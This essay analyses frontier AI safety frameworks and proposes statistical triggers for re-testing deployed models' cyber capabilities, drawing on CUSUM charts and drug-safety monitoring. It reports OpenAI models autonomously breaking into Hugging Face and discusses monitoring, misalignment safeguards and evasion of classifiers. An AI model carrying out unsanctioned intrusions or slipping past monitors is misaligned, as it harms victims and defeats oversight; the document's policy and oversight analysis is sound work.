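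They found that the framework requires evaluations in none of the 24 categories and requests them in only a few, including cyberattacks. They also found that it encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities, because OpenAI removed that level and attached no safeguards to it. The framework also lets the chief executive bypass risk evaluations and reject the SAG's recommendations.

The lack of demands is a weaker criticism of the framework than it sounds. Coggins and colleagues reason that the framework is only a PDF file, so no voluntary policy could count as demanding anything on their scale, however strictly it was worded. The scale therefore can't be used to distinguish a carefully written trigger from a useless one. Since then, California's SB 53 has also made some published frameworks enforceable.

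The paper's finding about the chief executive is stronger, because OpenAI states outright that leadership can decide without the SAG. The paper also says that the chief executive co-leads the board committee that oversees him, but its source is a 2024 announcement of the committee's first members, which is weak evidence of who leads it now.

GovAI similarly criticised version 3 of Anthropic's policy for letting the company set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do broader outside reviews. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them. Even so, GovAI's analysts came to view the policy more favourably than they had at first, because of its Risk Reports and public list of safety goals.

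Mowshowitz is harsher, complaining that precise language became vague throughout and that a policy built for maximum flexibility requires maximum trust. Anthropic recommends that companies make a "strong argument" that they have controlled certain risks, but it would presumably decide for itself whether its argument was strong. He doesn't trust other developers to judge themselves either. He concedes that a government veto over releases would have its own dangers, and says he has no solution.

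He also wanted a better explanation of why cyber had disappeared from the policy, and proposed that each Risk Report include a section on the risks Anthropic left out. Anthropic would then have to defend the omission in writing every few months, though it wouldn't have to run a test.

Both critiques are about version 3.0, and Anthropic partly answered them in version 3.2, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review. Companies also don't always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and delayed some of its work on the model, even though this was costly.

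### Retesting a model that already has the top rating

In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating, one level above the High rating of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown.

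If a customer's scaffold later made the model ten times as productive, its rating would stay at Critical, because OpenAI has no higher level. An official could therefore reasonably question whether a new test is worth scarce specialists' time. Anthropic has a similar problem because its policy has no cyber rating for a new result to change.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI for dropping the Low and Medium levels in 2025. He argued that they had helped people think about a model's capabilities on a scale from 0.0 to 4.0, even if every new model was bound to reach at least Medium. Finer grades would now be more useful at the top of the scale, where OpenAI's strongest models are. Alternatively, OpenAI could keep its current levels and specify which test results would mean that a Critical model's current safeguards are inadequate. A new test could then lead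 to tighter access or better monitoring even if the rating stayed the same.

### The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face breach

Vague wording can also leave people disagreeing about whether a company has broken its own policy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, recounts a dispute from February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach High in cyber. Critics claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not demonstrated this ability.

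The framework's wording supports the critics' reading. In its table, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cyber, with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" come from the neighbouring column, which explains why hacking ability is dangerous. OpenAI's reading makes some sense given the rule's purpose, because a model that can't act for long without help is less likely to escape control.

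But the framework already lets OpenAI make that argument in a Safeguards Report, which may claim that a model lacks the ability to act autonomously and support the claim with autonomy evaluations. The SAG would then review the evidence. If OpenAI instead treats low autonomy as a reason the requirement doesn't apply, it doesn't have to write the argument down for the SAG.

OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguards depend on an ability that the company doesn't have to measure regularly. The framework lists long-range autonomy as a "Research Category", and OpenAI promises tests at each covered deployment only for its three "Tracked Categories". A model could therefore become autonomous enough in use to meet the condition for the safeguards without anyone noticing. The ambiguity was visible well before the dispute. In 2025, a footnote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised the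 question of whether the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

The argument resumed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. He also thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the framework, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-days. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, read the framework the same way and asked whether OpenAI disputed it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works.

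Tyler Johnson also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which could mean that a model must show it can take control of an operating system's kernel. It isn't clear that the exploits used against Hugging Face meet that standard, but GPT-6 Cyber's Linux results look much closer to it.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions but said it would publish a report after its review. On 7 August, it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High but did not say when, so readers can't tell whether the assessment took the breach into account.

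### The case for discretion

Developers have good reasons to want room for judgement. Cyber tests go out of date quickly, and a model may have seen an old test during training, as OpenAI feared when it ran ExploitBench on Astra. If OpenAI's policy had made ExploitBench the deciding test, the company would have had to rely on a score it didn't fully trust.

Tight schedules can make tests worse, which is partly why Anthropic gave up its three-month interval. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* claims that OpenAI has rushed evaluations before a launch, and suggests that a company unwilling to delay a launch would do better to keep a safety buffer than to fit in every test beforehand. A rule that required a full cyber evaluation within days of each alarming report could cause the same rushing. A low score from a hurried test may be worse than no score, because people will find it reassuring.

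Attackers and companies can also game published numbers. Attackers who know that ten flagged sessions prompt a review can spread their work across more accounts, and a company that knows one confirmed intrusion forces an expensive response can be slow to confirm one. GovAI lists a similar problem among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Milder consequences may therefore lead to more honest findings. Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz accepts that Risk Reports are more likely to be honest and complete because they can't block a release.

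Discretion matters most for events that nobody foresaw. A list of triggers written in 2025 would probably not have included hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's framework for covering only dangers the company can name and measure, and a stricter list of triggers could have the same fault. Judgement can also work well, as it did when OpenAI restricted Astra before it was sure of the model's rating.

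*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post in favour of flexible policies, argues that people should judge each policy change on its merits rather than treat change itself as suspect. The post partly accepts the worry that vaguer policies leave "room for motivated reasoning". This worry is greater for re-evaluation than for most parts of a policy, because a developer that decides not to test also avoids producing the evidence that could prove it wrong.

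### Do these reasons excuse leaving out an owner, a deadline and a record?

The case for discretion supports letting people who know the model choose the test and perhaps decide exactly how much evidence is needed. It does little to justify having no one responsible, because an official's responsibility remains when a benchmark goes out of date, and attackers gain nothing from knowing that someone is responsible.

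The argument about rushed work applies to running a test. Deciding whether to run one is much quicker, so a policy could require that decision within three days and let the official set a realistic date for the result. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alerts about running agents already leaves room for judgement while making someone responsible and setting a time limit. A company with such a rule can also set a limit of days for deciding how to respond to a report about a customer.

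The best objection to a written record is that a note about a model doing something alarming could come out in a lawsuit or government investigation, so staff might write less candidly or not at all. A company could reduce this problem, though not remove it, by keeping the notes short and factual and limiting who can read them. But OpenAI has already accepted this risk for the reports that reach the SAG, which it promises to document. Without a similar note at the earlier stage, nobody can later tell a considered decision not to test from an oversight.

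Concern that an official could game the decision is a reason to keep a written record of it. An official who is also responsible for the launch might decide against testing every time, but a board member or outside reviewer could question ten written refusals in a row. The official would also have less reason to refuse if agreeing led only to a test, and any pause or new safeguard depended on the result.

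OpenAI could add all three when it rewrites its Preparedness Framework, a plan that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports. OpenAI has said the revision will bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but it hasn't said whether the revision will cover when to retest a model that customers are already using.

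## How could a numerical trigger be set, and what would it cost?

A developer could base a numerical trigger on the weekly count of misuse cases that its investigators have confirmed. Raw classifier flags won't work, because false alarms would hide even a doubling of real misuse. Surprising successes by the model need a separate rule, since a single one can matter more than a change in the weekly count. The figures below for traffic, cases and costs are illustrative unless a source is named, and a developer would have to replace them with its own.

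### Raw flags

Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations a week, and 100 of them are serious attempts to use the model for hacking. Its classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Each week it raises 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

If serious misuse doubles, the classifier raises another 90 true flags a week. But the weekly total also varies by chance. If conversations are independent of one another, the typical size of that variation (the standard deviation) is about the square root of the total, or 316 flags, so an extra 90 would not stand out. Even if the developer knew the normal rate exactly, it would need almost a year of flags before the doubling amounted to two standard deviations.

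A tiny change in the classifier would also hide the effect. If its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.101%, the developer would see about 1,000 more flags a week, eleven times as many as the doubling adds.

People can't check every flag. At five minutes each, checking 100,090 flags a week would take about 8,300 hours, the full working time of more than 200 people. The developer first needs automated triage, which Anthropic and OpenAI already use, and then people to investigate the flags that remain.

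### Confirmed cases

Suppose triage and investigation confirm an average of four cases a week in which someone used the model in a real intrusion. If the cases arise independently and at a steady rate, the weekly number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *x* cases when the average is λ is e^(−λ)λ^x/x!, so the developer can calculate how often any count will occur by chance.

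If cases average 4 a week, the chance of 10 or more in a week is 0.8%, so an alarm set at 10 would give a false alarm about once every 123 weeks. If the average doubled to 8, that chance would rise to 28%, and the alarm would take an average of about 3.5 weeks to sound. Setting the alarm at 8 would cut that delay to 1.8 weeks but cause a false alarm about every 20 weeks.

Neither rule takes earlier weeks into account. Counts of 8, 9 and 9 would never set off an alarm at 10, although three such weeks in a row would be very unusual if the average were still 4. A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total across weeks. Each week the developer adds the new count and subtracts a fixed reference value, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit.

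*The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard reference value as (λ₁ − λ₀)/ln(λ₁/λ₀), where λ₀ is the normal average and λ₁ is the higher average the chart should detect. For averages of 4 and 8, this is 4/ln 2, or about 5.8. The total tends to fall back towards zero in normal weeks, when the count is usually below 5.8, and to climb once the average has doubled.

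For simplicity, the developer could round the reference value to 6. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance*, a study of emergency-service data from the 2009 pandemic, also rounded reference values of one or more. With a limit of 5, weekly counts of 7, 8 and 8 would bring the running total of the excess over 6 to 1, 3 and then 5. The alarm would sound in the third week, even though no weekly count reached 10.

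The table compares the rules, assuming a normal average of 4 and a running total of zero when the rise begins.

| Alarm rule (illustrative) | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a doubling | Average time to catch a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more cases in a week | 123 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 11.9 weeks |
| 8 or more cases in a week | 20 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| Running total reaches 5 | 173 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 9.3 weeks |
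| Running total reaches 3 | 38 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 5.1 weeks |

The chart with a limit of 5 beats the alarm at 10 on every measure. The chart with a limit of 3 gives half as many false alarms as the alarm at 8 but reacts a little more slowly, so the choice between those two is less clear.

The influenza study also started its chart's running total above zero, a head start that lets the total reach the alarm threshold sooner. This would suit the first weeks after a release, when the developer knows least about how people will use the model, but it makes early false alarms more likely.

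False alarms also become more frequent as a developer tracks more kinds of case. If it tracked 20 independent kinds, each with an alarm that sounded falsely once every 123 weeks on average, it would get a false alarm about every six weeks.

A bigger difficulty is that a new model has no history from which to estimate its normal weekly average. Heidema and colleagues cite earlier advice to collect at least 200 observations first, which would take almost four years with weekly counts. They found that if an average estimated from limited data is used without correction, the chart has a 40 to 60% chance of giving false alarms more often than it should. For example, a developer might estimate an average of 4 from twelve weeks of data when the true figure is 4.6, which is an ordinary error with so little data. Its alarm, set at 10, would then go off falsely every 51 weeks on average instead of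 every 123.

Heidema and colleagues propose more cautious limits that allow for this uncertainty, and they let the user reduce it with outside knowledge. In a retrospective test on chikungunya infections among travellers, this version detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. A developer could similarly use its previous model's record as a guide if the two models' safeguards are comparable.

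Detecting a change in a rate also takes longer when events are rare. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes charts that hospital staff could use to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low Apgar score, a sign that a newborn is in poor condition. For first-time mothers, with a normal rate of 0.6%, the chart needed an average of 710 births to detect the rise and gave a false alarm every 1,730. For other mothers, whose normal rate was about half as high, it needed 1,460 births. A developer would wait far too long to detect a change in the rate of something that happens once a year, so the most serious events need a rule that a single case can trigger.

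### What one unexpected success can contradict

Suppose evaluators give a model 60 attempts at an intrusion and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 5%, it would still fail 60 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 5%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

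Suppose customers make 10,000 comparable attempts and one succeeds. That shows the model can do the task, but it is consistent with the claim that the model succeeds only rarely, since even a 5% success rate, which the evaluation couldn't rule out, would produce about 500 successes.

Evidence from use can therefore contradict an evaluation report only if the report states a rate. If the stated rate is at most *u*, then *n* comparable attempts should produce at most *nu* successes on average. The evidence contradicts the report when the observed number of successes would be very unlikely even at a rate of *u*. The last column below uses a 1% chance as the cut-off for "very unlikely".

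| Claim in the evaluation report | Failed attempts needed to support it, with no successes | Successes in 10,000 comparable attempts that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds less than 5% of the time | 60 | About 550 |
| Less than 0.1% | 3,000 | 19 |
| Less than 0.001% | 300,000 | 2 |
| Cannot succeed | No number is enough | 1 |

A more precise claim is easier to contradict, but supporting it takes more runs and so costs more. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI reported for its larger token budget, 60 runs would cost $600, 3,000 would cost $30,000, and 300,000 would cost $3 million. These figures exclude the cost of paying people to build the test and read the results.

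The report also has to specify what counts as a comparable attempt. It should give the token budget and scaffold, describe the target's defences, define success, and state how much human help the model received. Otherwise the developer can dismiss almost any later success as a different kind of task.

If a customer succeeds with ten times the tested token budget, that doesn't contradict the measured rate, but it suggests that the test no longer covers how people use the model. This is a good reason to test again with the larger budget.

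Developers may be able to predict rare successes without running hundreds of thousands of tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. For each test query, the paper estimates the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour if asked repeatedly.

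They then look at the most dangerous queries. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points fall roughly on a straight line. They extend this line to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

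A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it would still help. If a report predicted between 1 and 100 successes in the first month, 1,000 successes would contradict it, and the developer would have recorded that prediction before launch. However, Jones and colleagues assume that real queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt, and their misuse experiments concerned dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Sampling a short answer many times also takes little compute, whereas each attempt at a long intrusion could use tens of millions of tokens.

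### What distorts the counts

A new classifier can change the number of confirmed cases even when nothing else has changed. If the share of cases it catches rises from 60% to 90%, an average of 4 confirmed cases a week becomes 6, and the alarm set at 10 will sound about once every 12 weeks.

The European Medicines Agency has had a similar experience with its data on drug side effects. According to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the number of merged records it created from duplicate reports more than doubled in 2025, from 52,661 to 106,666, even though staff examined slightly fewer pairs of possible duplicates than the year before. The agency attributes the rise partly to a change in its matching algorithm and partly to clearing a group of Canadian duplicates.

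A developer can avoid this confusion by running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic for several weeks. It can then adjust the baseline for the difference, or keep the old classifier running only for counting.

Bans can distort the count in either direction. Banning a prolific attacker reduces it for a while, even if the model has become more capable. If the attacker returns with several accounts, each may look like a new case. The Poisson calculation assumes that cases are independent, so this clustering makes false alarms more frequent than it predicts. For example, if cases always came in pairs and there were two pairs a week on average, the mean would still be 4 cases a week, but the alarm at 10 would sound falsely about every 19 weeks on average, because five pairs would set it off. Investigators should therefore count attackers or campaigns where they can, and treat linked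 accounts as one case.

Changes in who uses the model have a similar effect. If the number of customers doubles and the new ones resemble the old, the developer should expect twice as many cases. It can allow for this by counting cases per million agent sessions. But this rate can still mislead if the mix of customers changes, for instance because the developer admits thousands of professional penetration testers whose work looks like an attack. Counting cases separately for vetted and ordinary users would make such a change easier to see.

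Attackers may adapt to a published alarm level, though that is an assumption. A cumulative-sum chart offers some protection, because an attack spread over several weeks still raises the total. The developer could publish the form of the rule and share the exact limit only with auditors. It should also investigate a small random sample of unflagged sessions, because an attacker who has learned to avoid the classifier won't appear in the count.

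### How drug regulators decide what to investigate

Drug regulators have long had to detect new dangers from incomplete reports. They often don't know how many people took a drug, and a patient who falls ill after taking it may be ill for another reason.

One tool for monitoring drug safety is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the share for other drugs. In *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in a Japanese database, a signal requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance a little under 5% of the time. *Safety Evaluation of the Combination with Dexrazoxane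 and Anthracyclines* attributes these three conditions to the UK's medicines regulator. The antibiotics study also corrects for the number of comparisons, because checking thousands of drug-reaction pairs will produce some apparent signals by chance.

A developer could use the same calculation to compare models. Suppose that 12 of a new model's 300 confirmed misuse cases (4%) involve the model moving through a network by itself, compared with 20 of 2,000 cases (1%) for older models. The ratio is 4 and chi-squared is about 17, so the example passes easily. It also passes an alternative rule in a study listed by the European Medicines Agency. That rule requires at least three reports and a lower end above 1 for the ratio's 95% confidence interval.

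A developer can use the ratio without knowing how many attempts customers made. If the new model simply has more users, cases of every kind should increase together and the ratio should stay about the same. However, the ratio would also rise if a better classifier stopped phishing but not intrusions, since intrusions would then make up more of the remaining cases. And if a new scaffold made every model better at hacking, the ratio might not change.

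Waiting for three cases also makes less sense for autonomous intrusions than for drug side effects. A single illness after taking a drug may be a coincidence, but an intrusion that investigators have confirmed a model carried out by itself against a defended network is much less likely to be one, so waiting for two more victims would be hard to justify.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* recommends using objective criteria, when possible, to choose which combinations of drug and reaction to investigate. These criteria are only a first step, however. The agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) says that some statistical signals need no further investigation, and that some combinations need it even without a statistical signal.

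Under the guideline, staff first check whether the evidence is strong enough to justify more work. A designated expert or national regulator then has 30 days to decide whether the signal should go to the EU's drug-safety committee. If the committee wants a full assessment, the manufacturer normally gets two months to supply data and the committee takes another two months to assess it. A manufacturer must notify regulators of an urgent danger within three working days of recognising it.

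The guideline also requires a record of the dates, decisions and reasons at every stage, and whoever declines to confirm a signal has to justify this to the committee. (Regulators planned to update the guideline in 2026, after a change in the law ended manufacturers' duty to submit certain signals as separate notifications.)

Most signals end at an early stage. In 2025 the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals and closed 894 (74.4%) because the evidence didn't justify further analysis. By the end of the year, 33 (2.7%) had gone to the committee for assessment, and staff were still reviewing or monitoring most of the others. The committee assessed 60 signals in total, including those from national regulators. Twenty-six of these led to new information for patients and doctors, and 21 were still under assessment at year-end.

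Going by these figures, an alarm can be quite sensitive if the first response to it takes little work. A developer could likewise have someone review the cases whenever the count rises, and run a new capability test only when the review finds a good reason. The developer could also move much faster than drug regulators do, because it can put the same model back on a cyber range within days, whereas repeating a large clinical trial can take years.

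### Key risk indicators and other proposals for AI

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers first decide how much risk they will accept, such as a 1% annual chance of a given level of damage. They would then choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger, and key control indicators, which measure how well the protections work. When a risk indicator passes its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach its own threshold.

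In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, needs a specified level of security. The requirement is meant to keep the annual chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer can't reach that level of security, it has to stop development until it can.

Most of these indicators come from tests, but Campos and colleagues also include real-world evidence, such as new scaffolds or greater use of language models in cybercrime. After release, developers could track real incidents through their logs and set thresholds for that stage, in case the earlier risk estimates were too optimistic. The number of successful jailbreaks each month could be a control indicator.

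This gives developers a principled way to choose a threshold, because they would have to explain how much damage they expect at each level. The explanation would be shaky because, as Campos and colleagues acknowledge, it is still hard to link a test score to an amount of harm. They say that a significant number of real incidents could lead to new protections and, separately, that developers should repeat capability evaluations during deployment, but they don't say how many incidents would require a new evaluation. A developer should probably set that number, because it can't choose the right protections without knowing what the model can now do.

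Numbers are also of little use without a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that one developer scored risks out of 64 before and after its protections but didn't say how low the remaining risk had to be. The graders gave the developer's control indicators a score of 6%.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring after release as comparing what happens in the real world with what the developer's risk analysis predicted. The information can come from how companies integrate and use the model, how people use the resulting applications, and the incidents and effects that follow. A trigger for a new cyber evaluation needs all three kinds of information, because the developer and the victim each see only part of an attack.

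The paper also discusses identifiable patterns in a model's output that could help investigators trace it, though researchers still have to work out how to use these patterns without harming privacy. With open-weight models, an attacker could also try to remove the pattern or rewrite the output.

The calculations above depend on detection and false-positive rates that only the developer knows. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators check these rates. They could send agent traffic through the live monitoring system to see whether the system covers it, and review how often flags are false. During training, they could check whether flags reach human reviewers in time to affect the run. With this access, an evaluator could also tell the public whether a month with few flags reflected little misuse or poor monitoring, without revealing exactly what the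 monitor misses.

### A complete trigger

The trigger below applies to the earlier example of a released model that starts breaking into defended networks after a customer builds a better scaffold. All figures are illustrative.

| Part | Text of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Signal | A confirmed case in which the model got from an initial foothold to control of a defended network without human steering. Investigators check that the success was real and record the target's defences, the scaffold and any human help. Reports from customers, victims and outside researchers count. |
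| Baseline | No successes in 60 test runs of up to 100 million tokens each, so a success rate below about 5%. No confirmed cases since release, in an estimated 10,000 comparable attempts. |
| Threshold | One confirmed case. In addition, if the running total of confirmed misuse cases reaches 3 on the chart, investigators re-read recent cases to look for one that qualifies. |
| Person responsible | The head of cyber evaluations, or a named deputy, neither of whom may have approved the launch. Any refusal to test goes to the board's safety committee with written reasons. |
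| Deadline | Investigators confirm or reject a reported case within 7 days. The official decides within 3 more days, and the result is due 21 days after that. |
| Test to be run | 60 runs on the original range and 60 on a copy of the kind of network that the model broke into, with safeguards off, up to 100 million tokens per run and the best scaffold seen in use. Security staff approve the test environment first. |
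| Consequence | The developer blocks the scaffold for unvetted users during the test. If every run fails, it lifts the block and publishes the new upper limit. If any run succeeds, it reviews the model's rating and safeguards within 14 days and sets a new baseline. |

The 7-day limit stops investigators from delaying the official's decision by leaving a case unconfirmed. Without the new baseline, one case would keep triggering the same test. If the new test showed that the model succeeded in 2% of runs, the developer would work out how many successes to expect each week and use another cumulative-sum chart to look for an increase.

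Sixty runs on each network would detect a low success rate more reliably than the 20 in the first section's example. If the model's true success rate were 5%, all 20 runs would fail 36% of the time, while all 60 would fail about 5% of the time. With a true rate of 1%, all 60 would still fail more than half the time. If no run succeeds, the published result should therefore be an upper limit on the success rate, not a claim that the model can't succeed.

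Specialists' time costs far more than computing. If a run with this larger token limit costs $20, the 120 runs cost $2,400. Five specialists working for three weeks at $5,000 a week each would cost $75,000, and preparing the second network might bring the total to around $100,000.

A company that tests every six months would discover the change after about 13 weeks on average. The trigger would produce a result within 31 days, saving about nine weeks. If better safeguards would prevent $1 million of damage a week, finding a real change nine weeks earlier would be worth $9 million. The $100,000 test would then pay for itself if it had just over a 1% chance of finding such a change. If the safeguards would prevent only $100,000 a week, the chance would have to be about 11%. After a confirmed intrusion that nobody expected, the chance seems likely to be at least that high.

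An ordinary rise in misuse is a weaker reason for a full test. With the running total's limit set at 3, the chart would give about 1.4 false alarms a year. If each led to a $100,000 test, the false alarms would cost about $137,000 a year, compared with $30,000 for a limit of 5. With the lower limit, the developer would detect a doubling of misuse about a week sooner. If one real doubling happened each year, the lower limit would be worth the extra cost only if a week's delay cost more than about $116,000. But if each alarm led only to a $5,000 review of recent cases, the false alarms would cost about $7,000 a year, so the developer could easily afford the lower limit.

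Restrictions on customers could cost more than the test. If the temporary block lost the company $50,000 a day for 21 days, the total cost would rise from $100,000 to $1.15 million. Even with $1 million of preventable damage a week, the test would need about a 13% chance of finding a real change to justify that total. Blocking one scaffold should cost much less than taking the whole model offline.
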